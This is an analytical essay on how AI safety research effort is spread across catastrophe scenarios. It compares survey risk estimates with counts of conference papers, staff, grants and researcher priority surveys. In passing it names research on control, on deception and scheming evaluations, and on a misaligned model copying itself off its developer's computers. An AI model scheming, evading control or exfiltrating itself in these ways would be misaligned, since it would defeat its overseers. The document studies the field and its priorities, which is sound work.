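| Safety of language models | 82 |
| Safety of reinforcement learning | 29 |
| AI security | 21 |
| Control | 11 |
| Multi-agent alignment | 11 |
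| Interdisciplinary | 10 |
| Agent foundations | 8 |
| Lock-in risk | 2 |
| Six other categories | 18 |

The rows come to 624, four more than the compiler's own total, which makes no practical difference.

Multi-agent alignment and lock-in risk (the danger that some set of values or rulers becomes permanent) together have 13 FTEs, or 2% of the technical total. Multi-agent alignment has 11, with eight in Vincent Conitzer's group and three at Softmax, and lock-in risk has two, both at Formation Research. With numbers this small, one new group of ten people studying how AI systems bargain with each other would almost double the multi-agent figure.

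The "miscellaneous" category contains a third of the technical staff. It includes Google DeepMind and several training programmes, whose people work on many topics, so the other rows are better read as minimums than as totals. Apart Research appears in it twice, once with 10 FTEs and once with 40.

The count has the opposite problem with Anthropic, where it puts all 40 technical safety staff under interpretability. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists 13 safety teams at the company, and interpretability is only one of them. Others work on control, evaluations, safeguards and the character of Anthropic's models. If only half of the 40 worked on interpretability, the total for interpretability across the field would fall from 122 to about 100, which would still be among the largest categories.

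The company figures also look low. The count gives OpenAI 15 technical FTEs, but Arb Research names 17 people there and calls them only "some names". A few of the 17 may spend little time on safety, which would narrow the difference. The count gives Google DeepMind 30, and Arb's partial list already has 29 names.

The non-technical list is harder to use because it sorts staff by the kind of work they do and doesn't give the subject. Of its 489 FTEs at 45 organisations, 223 are in governance, 161 in research, 79 in advocacy and the remaining 26 in forecasting, support for whistleblowers and monitoring of AI companies. A researcher at the Centre for the Governance of AI, which has 40 FTEs on the list, could spend the year on export controls, coups or how companies report accidents, and the entry would be the same.

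Many of the 489 don't do research in the usual sense either. The largest entry is the European AI Office, a regulator, with 50. Pause AI, which campaigns to halt development of the most advanced systems, has 20. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence in Cambridge is listed with 25, but a member of staff thought perhaps a quarter of its work concerned the governance of transformative AI. The compiler accepted that some of these estimates were too high.

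Any work on war, arms races and seizures of power is still most likely to be in this half of the workforce. The published categories don't show whether 10 or 200 of these people work on such questions.

### Lines of technical research

Arb Research estimated how many people worked on each line of technical research between December 2024 and November 2025. It divided the field into about 70 research agendas, loosely defined as groups of papers and people with similar methods or aims.

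| Agenda | Estimated FTEs |
|---|---|
| Iterative alignment (improving a model's behaviour by correcting its outputs) | over 500 |
| Reverse engineering of models | 100–200 |
| Safeguards, capability evaluations and red-teaming | over 100 each |
| Synthetic data for alignment | 50–150 |
| Sparse coding (splitting a model's activity into separate concepts) | 50–100 |
| Evaluations for deception | 30–80 |
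| Evaluations for scheming | 30–60 |
| Evaluations for weapons of mass destruction | 10–50 |
| Control | 5–50 |
| Tools for aligning multiple AI systems | 10–15 |
| Theory for aligning multiple AI systems | 10 |
| Learning-theoretic agenda (a mathematical theory of aligned agents) | 3 |

The largest estimate, for iterative alignment, is almost as big as the whole technical workforce in the September 2025 count. Arb Research reached it by including the teams that fine-tune models at most AI companies, and qualified the figure with "in some sense". As with papers on alignment training, an analyst could class an engineer's work on training a model to follow instructions as either alignment or product development, and that choice changes the estimate by several hundred FTEs.

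At the other end, the review lists six "multi-agent first" agendas with between 5 and 15 FTEs each. Two concern interactions among AI systems. The other four concern what AI systems should be aligned to, if not one person's wishes: human practices and institutions, a social contract, the values of many different communities, or larger systems such as markets and cultures. The six estimates add up to between 40 and 65 FTEs, but the true number is probably lower because some people are listed under several agendas.

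The review's 14 interpretability agendas total about 380 to 930 FTEs, with the same risk of double counting. That is at least three times the 122 in the staff count. Most of the difference presumably comes from academics and company researchers whom the staff count left out or put in another category.

These estimates are rough. The reviewers spent about two hours on each entry, used only public information and described themselves as non-specialists in almost all of it. They asked 50 technical researchers to check the parts closest to their expertise, but some errors remained. After publication, a reader from AE Studio, a company with its own alignment agenda, found that the review had invented titles for three of the company's papers and listed a critique of its work that did not seem to exist. The published page now has the right titles. Such a mistake is weak evidence about the accuracy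 of the staffing estimates, but it does show that some entries were only lightly checked.

The review's stated scope also excludes policy, strategy, general resilience and misuse, but its table shows that technical researchers do work on misuse. It includes evaluations for weapons of mass destruction, as well as safeguards, which companies use partly to stop people from getting dangerous help. Another agenda, with 10 to 100 FTEs, tries to make openly released models harder to repurpose for harm.

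Arb Research also acknowledged a bias towards "legible work on legible problems", meaning problems on which someone can already write a paper. This seriously limits comparison with the 2020 survey, because few of the "other scenarios" that the survey's respondents described had a public write-up. A researcher working out what one of those scenarios might look like would probably have little to show the reviewers.

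Gradual loss of control isn't listed as a separate research agenda. The paper *Gradual Disempowerment*, by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, is listed under the agenda on whose values AI should follow. *Agentic Interpretability*, which is presented as a strategy against the same danger, is listed under interpretability. Work on this scenario may therefore be spread across headings that don't mention it, which would make it easy to undercount.

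### Grants

Funders' totals are large and mostly uninformative about scenarios. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF), which distributes money from the investor Jaan Tallinn, recommended about $34 million for 89 organisations in 2025. An analyst looked at each organisation's website and sorted the money by cause:

| Cause | Best estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|
| AI | $29.4 million | $28.2–30.6 million |
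| Biosecurity | $2.6 million | $2.3–2.9 million |
| Other global catastrophic risks | $0.2 million | $0.03–0.3 million |
| Various | $2.1 million | $1.3–2.9 million |

The figures are ranges because some organisations work on more than one cause. The lower figure includes only grants to organisations that clearly specialise in the cause, and the upper figure includes the whole grant to every organisation that does any work on it.

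AI received 86% of the money, but the breakdown doesn't divide that by scenario. The other categories give some indirect evidence, since biosecurity work could prevent a catastrophe in which someone uses AI to make a pathogen. Nuclear risk would come under "other global catastrophic risks", which received at most $292,000. The analyst had the impression that SFF used to fund a wider range of causes, including more work on nuclear war, but had looked at the earlier years in less detail.

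Coefficient Giving's figures are no more specific. According to Manifund, the public database lists 189 grants worth $324.3 million in 2025 from its fund for transformative AI, and 75 worth $240.6 million so far in 2026. A separate fund for opportunities across global catastrophic risks made 43 grants worth $85 million in 2025. In September 2026 Coefficient Giving put its own 2025 total for technical AI safety, security and field-building at $351 million. Field-building means recruiting and training people and supporting the organisations they work in, so it may not be aimed at any particular scenario.

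Longterm Wiki's *All Source Checks* quotes a LessWrong analysis of the $28 million that Open Philanthropy, as it was then called, gave to technical AI safety in 2024. Evaluations and benchmarking received 68% of it, or about $19 million. But evaluations can concern different catastrophe scenarios, since one could test whether a model can help make a weapon and another whether it deceives its operators. The total is less than a tenth of what the same funder reported a year later for a somewhat wider set of activities, so the 2024 proportions may no longer hold.

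*A genealogy of AI safety* lists $763.6 million in individual grants across AI safety up to mid-2026, from governments and philanthropists. Of this, field-building received $326.1 million, evaluations $96.7 million and interpretability only $1.04 million.

The grant total for interpretability is strikingly small for the largest subdomain at the conferences, but a small total can mean that a topic has other sources of support. Grant totals leave out company spending and investment, such as the $50 million that investors put into Goodfire, a start-up that specialises in interpretability. Lists of safety funding also leave out university researchers' salaries and general research grants.

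The list of grants is also incomplete. It includes $176.8 million from Open Philanthropy over all years, while the funder's database shows almost twice as much for 2025 alone. Only $1.5 million of this is for evaluations, compared with $19 million in the analysis of 2024. The two analysts may have used different definitions, but a difference that large suggests many grants are missing.

Spending totals also depend on how budgets are classified. *A genealogy of AI safety* puts the budgets of the Canadian and Australian safety institutes under evaluations, but puts the British government's AI taskforce under field-building. The taskforce, now the AI Security Institute, runs one of the largest evaluation teams in the world. Counting its £100 million under evaluations would more than double the total for that category.

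A few funders state priorities closer to particular scenarios. Within AI safety, Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit, focuses on misuse, the welfare of AI systems and cooperation between advanced AI systems. It gave roughly $30 million in 2025, with no public breakdown by area. Even if all of that went to misuse and cooperation, it would be less than a tenth of Coefficient Giving's total. The balance may be changing. The OpenAI Foundation gave nothing to AI safety in 2025 but may give about $250 million in 2026, partly for biosecurity and cybersecurity, and Macroscopic plans to give $100 million.

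### Where the measures agree and differ

Paper and staff counts both show that far more people study the insides of AI systems than study how several systems interact. Interpretability papers outnumber multi-agent safety papers by about 15 to 1 at the conferences. In the September 2025 staff count, the ratio is 11 to 1. In Arb Research's estimates, it is about 13 to 1 using the middle of each range and all six multi-agent agendas, or nearly 30 to 1 using only the two agendas that concern interactions among AI systems. Because these sources use different methods and their absolute numbers differ severalfold, the similar ratios are more persuasive together than any one of them is alone. No grant total for multi-agent work is available for comparison.

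Paper and staff counts differ most on governance. Policy and governance account for 1% of the conference papers, while non-technical staff make up nearly half of the September 2025 count. Governance researchers rarely publish at these conferences, so papers alone would make the field appear to ignore politics. Counting staff instead would suggest that politics is half of the field's work, which is also misleading if many of those staff are regulators and campaigners.

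Control shows how quickly funding can grow ahead of paper and staff counts. It has nine conference papers in eight years and 11 FTEs in the staff count, though Arb Research found 22 papers and posts on it in a single year. Manifund reports that Coefficient Giving has since granted more than $70 million over two years to Redwood Research, the organisation most closely associated with control. Redwood had ten people in the staff count. If the money pays for new researchers, their work will not appear in a count of papers until the experiments are finished, written up and reviewed.

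## Probabilities and effort side by side

To compare researchers' risk estimates with their work, we have to decide which scenario each kind of research would help prevent. Nobody has published these assignments for the conference papers. The assignments below are our judgements, and we calculated each scenario's share of papers or staff from the published counts.

### Sorting the papers

The simplest rule is to assign each of the conference tracker's 17 subdomains to the scenario it fits best. Eight fit misaligned AI: interpretability, alignment training, scalable oversight, monitoring, scheming and deception, agent foundations, control, and model organisms. They contain 1,406 of the 2,328 safety papers. Adversarial robustness, red-teaming, safeguards, dangerous-capability evaluations and biorisk fit misuse and contain 841 papers. The 45 papers on multi-agent safety are the closest match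 to war. The other 36, on policy, strategy and AI welfare, don't belong to any one scenario.

Some of these assignments are easy to dispute. Interpretability tools, which read a model's internal workings, could expose a hidden goal, but they could also show where the model stores knowledge about pathogens. Robustness is also hard to assign to one scenario, because *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) defines it as better worst-case performance on anomalous inputs, which covers both accidents and attacks. A second version of the sorting therefore treats interpretability and robustness as general-purpose work. A third does the same with red-teaming and dangerous-capability evaluations, since testers look for deception as well as for knowledge that would help a terrorist.

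| | 2020 survey, mean answers | Papers, by closest scenario | Papers, with interpretability and robustness as general-purpose | Papers, with testing as general-purpose too |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned AI | 45–54% | 60% | 32% | 32% |
| Misuse | 15–18% | 36% | 23% | 9% |
| War (survey) or multi-agent safety (papers) | 15–18% | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Other scenarios (survey) or policy, strategy and AI welfare (papers) | 25% | 1.5% | 1.5% | 1.5% |
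| General-purpose work | – | – | 41% | 56% |

Whether misaligned AI gets more or less than its share of research depends almost entirely on whether interpretability, which accounts for 28 percentage points, is counted under misalignment. There is a good case for counting it there. In Google DeepMind's plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), understanding why an AI system acts as it does is one of two defences against misalignment, while the defence against misuse centres on keeping dangerous capabilities away from malicious people.

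One compromise is to divide the 41% of papers that are general-purpose among the scenarios in proportion to the survey answers. Misaligned AI would then account for 51% to 54% of all papers, about the same as its share of the probability. The two shares match partly because the survey answers determined how the general-purpose papers were divided. Still, the match shows that the conference papers are weak evidence that researchers study misalignment more than their fears would justify.

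### Misuse

Misuse is the only scenario that may get more research than researchers' estimates would suggest. Under the simplest rule for classifying papers, its share of papers is about twice its share of probability in the survey. That share of papers is still higher than the survey figure when robustness papers are excluded, and falls below it only if red-teaming and capability evaluations are also counted as general-purpose research.

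Many of these papers may have little to do with catastrophes, since the tracker didn't score them for relevance to catastrophes and only three have biorisk as their main topic. But the same doubt applies to papers on alignment training, so it doesn't clearly change how the two groups compare.

The apparent surplus probably doesn't extend to people who use AI to seize or keep power. *Updated Look At Long-Term AI Risks* gives three examples of the survey's misuse scenario: terrorists with superweapons, a dictatorship that uses AI to crush dissent forever, and billionaires who become a permanent oligarchy. Most of the research seems to address the terrorists. For example, Delaney and colleagues describe an "unlearning" method that reduced a model's score on questions about dangerous biology and hacking to nearly the level of random guessing, with little loss of ability elsewhere. That would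 help against someone who wants a pathogen, but a government doesn't need a model trained in virology to monitor dissidents. A ruler who controls the model could also switch off its filters.

### War and conflict

The share for multi-agent safety is 2% in every version of the table. To reach even 15%, the low end of the survey's average for war, it would need about 350 papers instead of 45. That would mean the tracker's language model had put about 300 relevant papers in the wrong subdomain, which seems unlikely. Adding all the policy and strategy papers would raise the share to only 3.4%.

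Another count points the same way. Delaney and colleagues examined 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024:

| Research area | Papers | Closest scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Enhancing human feedback | 31 | Misaligned AI |
| Interpretability | 19 | Misaligned AI |
| Robustness | 10 | Misuse |
| Safety evaluations | 9 | Misuse |
| Power-seeking tendencies | 3 | Misaligned AI |
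| Honest AI | 3 | Misaligned AI |
| Safety by design | 2 | Misaligned AI |
| Unlearning | 2 | Misuse |
| Model organisms | 1 | Misaligned AI |
| Multi-agent safety | 0 | War |
| Control | 0 | Misaligned AI |

The last column, which is not theirs, uses the same simple rule as before. The result is 74% for misaligned AI, 26% for misuse and 0% for war.

The figure of zero is too low, as Delaney and colleagues acknowledge. They gave each paper only one category, and their search missed relevant work by DeepMind, such as Melting Pot, a set of tests for cooperation among several AI systems. It missed some papers because the first author was from outside DeepMind, and others because their titles lacked the right keywords. But adding the four missed papers they cite from 2022 and 2023 would raise the multi-agent share to only about 5%.

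*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) also concludes that the vast majority of safety research has considered a single AI system, often with a single human in mind. It gives examples rather than a count, and its focus on multi-agent risks is some reason to stress their neglect. However, the counts of papers and staff suggest that the conclusion is right.

Even the 2% probably overstates how much of this research is about war. Delaney and colleagues' list of dangers under multi-agent safety includes self-driving cars that collide, pricing software that keeps fuel expensive, and trading algorithms like those that contributed to the 2010 "flash crash". It also includes the danger that an AI system meant to supervise another might collude with it, which is a misalignment problem. None of these involves a government deciding whether to attack. *Technical AI safety research taxonomy attempt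 2025* (2025), a proposed classification of the field, puts multi-agent work under alignment, next to scalable oversight. Under that classification, 62% of the conference papers count as research on misaligned AI, and no subdomain is left for war.

### Gradual loss of control and unwritten scenarios

The survey's figure for misaligned AI includes 15% to 18% for Part 1 of "What failure looks like", the mild form of gradual loss of control. The tracker has no subdomain for that scenario, but some people at the conferences may still work on it.

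Research on alignment training and scalable oversight fairly directly addresses the badly chosen targets in Part 1, and together those subdomains have 621 papers, or 27% of the total. In the city police example, better oversight could help officials notice that the system was suppressing reports. The subdomains don't cover why the officials can no longer switch the system off once they have noticed. That depends on how institutions come to rely on AI, which a researcher could study without training a model.

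Saeri and colleagues argue that technical safeguards on a model cannot resolve risks that come from market structure and the distribution of AI's benefits. They assign those risks to competition policy, labour protections and governance. This may be a reason not to expect research on gradual loss of control at machine-learning conferences. A low count of technical papers on the topic is therefore only weak evidence of neglect, unless governance researchers aren't studying it either.

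The "other scenarios" are even harder to match with research. Clarke and colleagues recommended looking for new scenarios and working out the known ones in more detail, and thought that people had put relatively little effort into either. The nearest subdomain is strategy and forecasting, with eight papers, or 0.3%. Essays and reports are a more natural place for this work than papers, so the true share of effort is probably higher. General-purpose research might also help with a scenario that nobody has described.

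### What staff counts change

The gap can almost disappear when effort is measured in staff instead of papers. The September 2025 count lists 1,109 full-time equivalent staff at active organisations, of whom 13, or about 1%, are listed under multi-agent alignment or lock-in risk. But if all 489 non-technical staff are also counted towards scenarios other than misalignment, the share rises to 45%, close to the 50% of the probability that the median respondent in 2020 left for those scenarios.

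Neither figure is a believable estimate of effort. Getting 1% requires assuming that no governance researcher works on war, arms races or coups, and getting 45% requires assuming that none works on misaligned AI, although much of AI policy concerns how companies test and control their own models.

For effort to match the survey, 15% of the 1,109 people, or about 166, would have to work on conflict. The multi-agent row includes 11, so the other 155 would have to come from the non-technical organisations. That is almost a third of those organisations' staff, and nearly as many as the 161 whose employers the compiler categorised as "research". It seems a lot for one subject, given that the list also includes regulators and campaigners, but it is consistent with the published categories.

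Conflict therefore clearly gets little technical research relative to its estimated probability, but it is uncertain whether this holds for the field as a whole. The same is true of the institutional side of gradual loss of control. There is no clear shortage of papers or staff on misuse.

### Six years between the answers and the papers

Researchers answered the survey in August 2020, while three quarters of the conference papers come from 2025 and 2026. Some of the apparent gap could exist because researchers have since changed their minds.

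That would explain the gap on conflict only if their average probability for war had fallen from at least 15% to about 2%. There is no sign of such a fall, though the newer evidence is indirect. In late 2025, Saeri and colleagues' broader panel rated a catastrophe from misalignment no more likely than one from weapons and cyberattacks or from power centralisation. Those estimates can't replace the survey column in the table, but they make it harder to argue that everyone now expects misalignment and little else.

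Concern about AI in general may have grown. At a summit in February 2026, 59 attendees who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% for human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100. The median for an AI catastrophe in the 2020 survey was about 10%, but the questions and the people were different. A higher total also doesn't show how the risk is divided among scenarios, since everyone's estimate could have doubled while war's share stayed the same.

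Comparing the survey only with papers from its own period would avoid the difference in dates, but the conferences accepted just 105 safety papers from 2020 to 2022. Adversarial robustness was the largest subdomain among them, so the early research didn't closely match researchers' fears in 2020 either.

### Whether the survey can guide priorities

In March 2023, Maxime Riche used the survey to estimate the importance of different research fields. He paired each scenario with one field that would make it less likely, choosing among AI alignment, a partial or "naive" form of alignment, and cooperation, and weighted the scenarios by their survey probabilities. On those assumptions, naive alignment was as important as work on the hard problems of alignment, and cooperation was half as important. The results stayed similar when he allowed some scenarios to happen before others.

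Riche was asking only about importance, not tractability or neglectedness, and he said the results confused him. Sam Clarke doubted that anyone could reasonably draw such conclusions from the survey, because respondents were very uncertain, the scenarios overlapped, and research fields do not match scenarios one to one.

The uncertainty of the estimates is the weakest of the three objections. Riche replied that it could be a reason to spread work over more scenarios and to improve the estimates, but not to discard the survey unless better information existed elsewhere. He seems right for a rough comparison. The survey team described the results as "signposts" to what people find plausible. The results can't settle whether war is more likely than misuse, because the averages are nearly the same, but the difference between war's average estimate of 15% and its 2% share of the papers is much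 larger. The average hides disagreement, however, and a researcher who gives war a 1% probability has no reason to think that 2% of the papers is too few.

The overlap between scenarios matters more, but not enough to remove the gap. The survey had no rule for classifying a war that ends in an AI takeover, so some of the probability on war may belong with misaligned AI. Even if half of the probability on war belongs there, war would still have 7.5% to 9%, about four times the share of multi-agent papers.

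Clarke's third objection is the most serious, and it applies to the table above as much as to Riche's calculation. A field can affect several scenarios at once. Its importance is then a sum over all of them:

importance of a field = sum of [P(scenario | AI catastrophe) × share of that scenario's risk the field would remove]

Riche's method assumes that each field removes risk from only one scenario. An invented example assigns 50% to misaligned AI, 16% to war and 16% to misuse. If success in alignment research would remove half the risk from misaligned AI (25 percentage points), and success in cooperation research would remove half the risk of war (8 points), then alignment research is about three times as important.

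Now suppose that cooperation would also remove a tenth of the risk from misaligned AI, because rival developers would feel less pressure to skip safety tests. That adds 5 points, for a total of 13. Suppose also that alignment research makes misuse a fifth more likely. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) describes such a trade-off, in which an AI system that reliably does what its user wants is also more useful to someone who wants to do harm. That subtracts 3.2 points from alignment, leaving 21.8. Alignment is now less than twice as important as cooperation, although no scenario has become more or less likely.

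Riche accepted that a more precise model would help. But Clarke's own example was the field of cooperation. If that field reduces the risk from misaligned AI as well as from war, it deserves more weight than the probability of war alone would give it, and the small amount of technical research on it is harder to explain. The objection would shrink the gap only if research on single AI systems also prevented wars. It might in some cases, for instance if two governments could use interpretability tools to check that neither had broken an agreement about military AI. But a large share of the interpretability papers would have to be useful in that way to close the gap.

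Clarke also thought that "improving cooperation" and "hard AI alignment" were too abstract to compare, and that comparing specific plans would be much more useful. Riche agreed, but pointed out that broad comparisons take far less effort. They are good enough to show where research is scarce. But Clarke's argument is better for deciding what to fund, since improving cooperation could mean a hotline between two governments or a theorem about bargaining between AI systems, and one might be many times more valuable than the other. The survey doesn't help with that choice, because Clarke and colleagues asked what would go wrong and left the question of what to do about it to other surveys.

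## Which work researchers say should grow or shrink

Several groups have asked people in the field which work should get more attention, and the answers partly match the areas with few papers and staff. Attendees at a 2026 summit most wanted more work on AI-enabled human takeover, and technical specialists surveyed a year earlier gave high ratings to research on interactions among AI systems. Few people work on either topic. However, both samples were small, and people can want more work on a topic for different reasons.

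### The 2026 summit survey

The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in work on existential risk. In February 2026, before that year's meeting, the organisers asked attendees whether the community should direct more or fewer resources to each of several risks and fields "on the current margin". Respondents chose one of five answers, which the organisers scored from −2 for "much less" to +2 for "much more". The published results cover the 59 people who agreed to share their answers, and include these averages:

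| Risk or field | Average score |
|---|---|
| AI-enabled human takeover | +0.78 |
| Better futures (making the long-run future go well, beyond avoiding catastrophe) | +0.51 |
| Misaligned AI takeover | −0.14 |

Of the 59 respondents, 43 (73%) wanted "more" or "much more" work on human takeover. The organisers gave a permanent authoritarian state as their example of such a takeover.

Respondents disagreed about whether work on misaligned takeover should get more resources, and its overall score was close to neutral. If all 59 people answered, their scores added up to about −8, the same as if eight people had said "less" and everyone else had given the neutral answer. Those who expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) by 2032 leaned towards more resources, and those who expected it later leaned substantially towards fewer. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could do more than 90% of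 the jobs in the 2025 economy better and more cheaply than people. The median respondent thought there was an even chance of this by 2033, so the dividing line is near the middle of the group.

The published comments don't explain why timelines matter. Someone who expects AGI in five years may think that only the alignment work already under way can help in time, while someone who expects it in fifteen may think there is time to build up other fields. People with shorter timelines also gave somewhat higher estimates of total risk, but the correlation was weak (−0.25), so timelines account for only about 6% of the variation in risk estimates.

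The median estimate of the chance of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%, and the mean was 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Some of this spread comes from different readings of "disempowerment". One respondent would not have counted it as disempowerment if people deliberately handed over to AI successors that kept many human values. Another put extinction alone below 10% and thought that permanent disempowerment might not make the future bad.

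The organisers asked only for this total, so nobody can check whether the people who wanted more work on human takeover also thought it was the most likely catastrophe.

They also asked which sub-fields most needed significantly more resources, and 58 people chose up to three each from a list of 14. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy and China–US relations were chosen most often. Technical AI safety research came tenth, chosen by about 15% of respondents. If everyone had picked three options at random, about 21% would have chosen each one, so technical research was below an even split, but not dramatically. Some people who left it out may have considered it the fourth most important.

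Of these results, the support for work on China–US relations comes closest to showing that researchers want more work on war. It is consistent with the shortage of technical research on conflict, but the people who chose it were probably thinking of diplomacy rather than technical research on multi-agent safety.

### What a vote for "more" can mean

The organisers were surprised that respondents leaned against more resources for misaligned takeover. Jan, who commented on the results, was not, because he found the question ambiguous. He guessed that some attendees had voted for more of everything, while others had assumed a fixed budget. There is some evidence for the first guess, as one respondent wrote that all the issues deserved much more support than they were getting, and had therefore answered according to which seemed most neglected.

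Someone who votes for more work on human takeover may think its share of the field's effort is too small, or may think every area needs more work and the current shares are about right. The vote alone doesn't show whether they want the field to divide its effort differently.

The difference between two scores is more informative than either score alone. Respondents who wanted every area to grow in proportion would give the same answer for each, which could raise all the averages but not create a gap between them. Human takeover scored 0.92 points higher than misaligned takeover on average, so at least some respondents must have wanted the balance to change.

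The answers don't show how far respondents wanted the balance of work to change, because the areas start from very different sizes. Suppose 1,000 people work on misaligned takeover and 50 on human takeover. Moving 50 people from misaligned takeover to human takeover would shrink the larger group by 5% and double the smaller one. A respondent who favoured this move could reasonably answer "less" for misaligned takeover and "much more" for human takeover, yet still want about 90% of these people to work on misaligned takeover.

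The scores can't be converted into probabilities either, since some respondents may have wanted more work on human takeover mainly because so few people work on it. In the published comments, respondents also gave reasons that have little to do with probability. One favoured work on human takeover partly because politicians and the public might find the threat easier to understand. Another wanted less effort on AI-enabled bioterrorism because national-security agencies would probably deal with it, but thought those agencies were more likely to bring about authoritarian rule than to prevent it.

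In memos they wrote for the summit, attendees broadly agreed that the field lacks talent more than money. If they are right, the fixed-budget reading is more realistic for the next year or two, because even when a funder can support two areas at once, an experienced researcher who moves to studying coups has to stop doing something else.

### Who answered the summit survey

Jan also objected to the choice of attendees. He thought the organisers had selected people partly for their agreement with a cluster of views, which he associated with effective altruism and two of the offices where its members work, Constellation and Trajan House. He estimated that the cluster represents about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. The organisers had also given priority in the reading list to memos in which prominent members of the community argued for more work on human takeover, so attendees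 could have repeated in the survey what they had just read.

One of the organisers accepted that the group was selective, as expected at an event about existential risk. Another commenter replied that this missed Jan's point, because several groups that worry about existential risk fall outside the cluster. The commenter named MIRI, campaigners for a pause in AI development, academic machine learning, Anthropic, and researchers on multi-agent and sociopolitical safety, and put Jan in the last group. An attendee thought about two and a half of the five groups had been decently represented.

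The organiser disagreed more firmly about the memos. Some people had seen them before answering, and some of the most popular ones stressed human takeover. But the organisers highlighted particular memos only at the start, and soon ranked memos by attendees' votes instead. Memos that called for more attention to risks from aligned AI (AI that does what its users want) received many votes, while some of the highlighted memos received fewer. The organiser did not have the full data, but thought that many attendees had probably completed the survey before reading any memos.

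The votes show that attendees liked the argument, but not whether they already believed it. The published results don't compare early answers with late ones, which would help answer that question. The memos may well have raised the score for human takeover, though it would be surprising if they accounted for the entire 73% majority among people who think about these questions professionally.

It is harder to tell which way the choice of attendees shifted the results. Another commenter pointed out that people who think AGI is far away are less likely to go into AI safety. In this sample, people with longer timelines wanted fewer resources for work on misaligned takeover, so including more of them might have lowered its score further. Including more people from MIRI would presumably have raised it.

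The attendees were not all researchers, either. *Summit on Existential Security 2023*, the announcement of an earlier meeting, describes a mix of people who work on the problems themselves and people who work on "meta-level" issues. The organisers wanted to connect the two groups, not to gather everyone who did the most valuable work. If the 2026 meeting had a similar mix, the preference for advocacy and governance over technical research may partly reflect who was invited.

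### Technical areas rated by specialists

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), the think tank that published Delaney and colleagues' count of company papers, also published a survey that covers the technical side in much more detail. *Expert Survey* (O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, 2025) divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas and left out governance. The team invited 515 researchers, most of whom had written papers on those areas, and 53 responded between December 2024 and March 2025. About half of the respondents were academics.

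Respondents chose the categories they knew and then rated areas within them. For each area, they gave their agreement with two statements on a scale from 1 to 5:

- Importance: solving the area's core problems and applying the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, defined as more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- Tractability: about $10 million of additional, targeted investment over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

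O'Brien and colleagues multiplied the two averages to get a score for "promise", with a maximum of 25. They left out 29 areas that had too few ratings and ranked the other 76. These are some of the results, with the number of raters in brackets:

| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which capabilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 (3) | 4.25 (4) | 21.25 |
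| 2 | Evaluations for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 (3) | 4.33 (3) | 20.22 |
| 3 | Testing models for deception, scheming, persuasion and awareness of their situation | 4.75 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 20.19 |
| 4 | Tools for tracking what AI agents do | 4.67 (9) | 4.22 (9) | 19.70 |
| 7 | Metrics and tests for multi-agent systems | 4.43 (7) | 4.14 (7) | 18.35 |
| 8 | Security of multi-agent systems | 4.57 (7) | 4.00 (6) | 18.29 |
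| 11 | Safety of interacting AI systems, and new abilities that emerge among them | 4.57 (7) | 3.86 (7) | 17.63 |
| 13 | Validating and applying interpretability methods | 4.38 (8) | 4.00 (7) | 17.50 |
| 15 | Control mechanisms for untrusted models | 4.00 (4) | 4.25 (4) | 17.00 |
| 17 | Detecting and preventing collusion among AI systems | 4.43 (7) | 3.80 (5) | 16.83 |
| 18 | Network effects and instability among many agents | 4.33 (6) | 3.83 (6) | 16.61 |
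| 56 | Peer incentives and automated mechanism design | 3.00 (4) | 3.75 (4) | 11.25 |
| 60 | Feature and circuit analysis (what the parts of a model do) | 3.43 (7) | 3.17 (6) | 10.86 |
| 64 | Mechanism design and multi-agent communication | 2.80 (5) | 3.50 (4) | 9.80 |
| 65 | Adversarial robustness to perturbations | 3.25 (4) | 3.00 (4) | 9.75 |

Every area in the survey's category for multi-agent interactions ranked in the top 30. IAPS's *Expert Survey*, a short web summary of the results, calls multi-agent systems "a critical priority". But only five to seven people rated each of the multi-agent areas near the top of the table, and they were probably mostly the same people, since respondents rated areas within the categories they had chosen. If one of the seven people who rated multi-agent metrics had answered both questions one point lower, that area would have dropped from 7th to 14th.

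The raters may also have favoured their own subject. O'Brien and colleagues had encouraged them to rate only areas they knew well, and could not check for bias because the answers were anonymous. But specialists in other subjects could have favoured their own work too, and many of them gave lower scores. For example, eight of the nine areas on scalable oversight and theoretical foundations with ten or more raters averaged under 4 for importance.

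The high ratings went to measuring, monitoring and securing groups of AI systems. Mechanism design, the study of rules and incentives that lead self-interested parties to cooperate, ranked much lower, at 56th and 64th. Its raters thought progress was fairly achievable but doubted it would prevent much harm. Yet this research seems the most directly relevant to preventing conflict between rival parties. The survey is some evidence that specialists wanted more multi-agent research, but very little that they wanted more technical research on war.

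Some of the most common kinds of safety research ranked low. Interpretability and adversarial robustness make up 41% of the conference papers on safety, but feature and circuit analysis ranked 60th and robustness to perturbations 65th. Checking whether interpretability methods work ranked 13th, so respondents seem to have valued testing the tools more than making more of them. They also disagreed sharply about circuit analysis, whose importance ratings had a variance of 2.95, compared with 0.29 for multi-agent security.

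O'Brien and colleagues also identified areas that respondents considered important but hard to advance with $10 million in two years. There are eight in their summary but nine in their table. Most concern computer security, such as controlling access to models, protecting their weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) and securing the supply chain. Access control had the widest gap, with 4.75 for importance and 2.75 for tractability. A model copying itself out of its developer's computers is an obvious concern in a misaligned takeover, and preventing this scored 4.00 for importance and 2.75 for tractability.

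Only those two areas scored below the neutral 3 for tractability, so "intractable" would be too strong a word for most of the list. Understanding how language models reason, which is on the list, is also among the 15 areas that O'Brien and colleagues call most promising. Respondents were judging the areas for a particular budget and deadline. O'Brien and colleagues recommend larger and longer programmes for the security work, so it may deserve more money than the areas at the top of the ranking.

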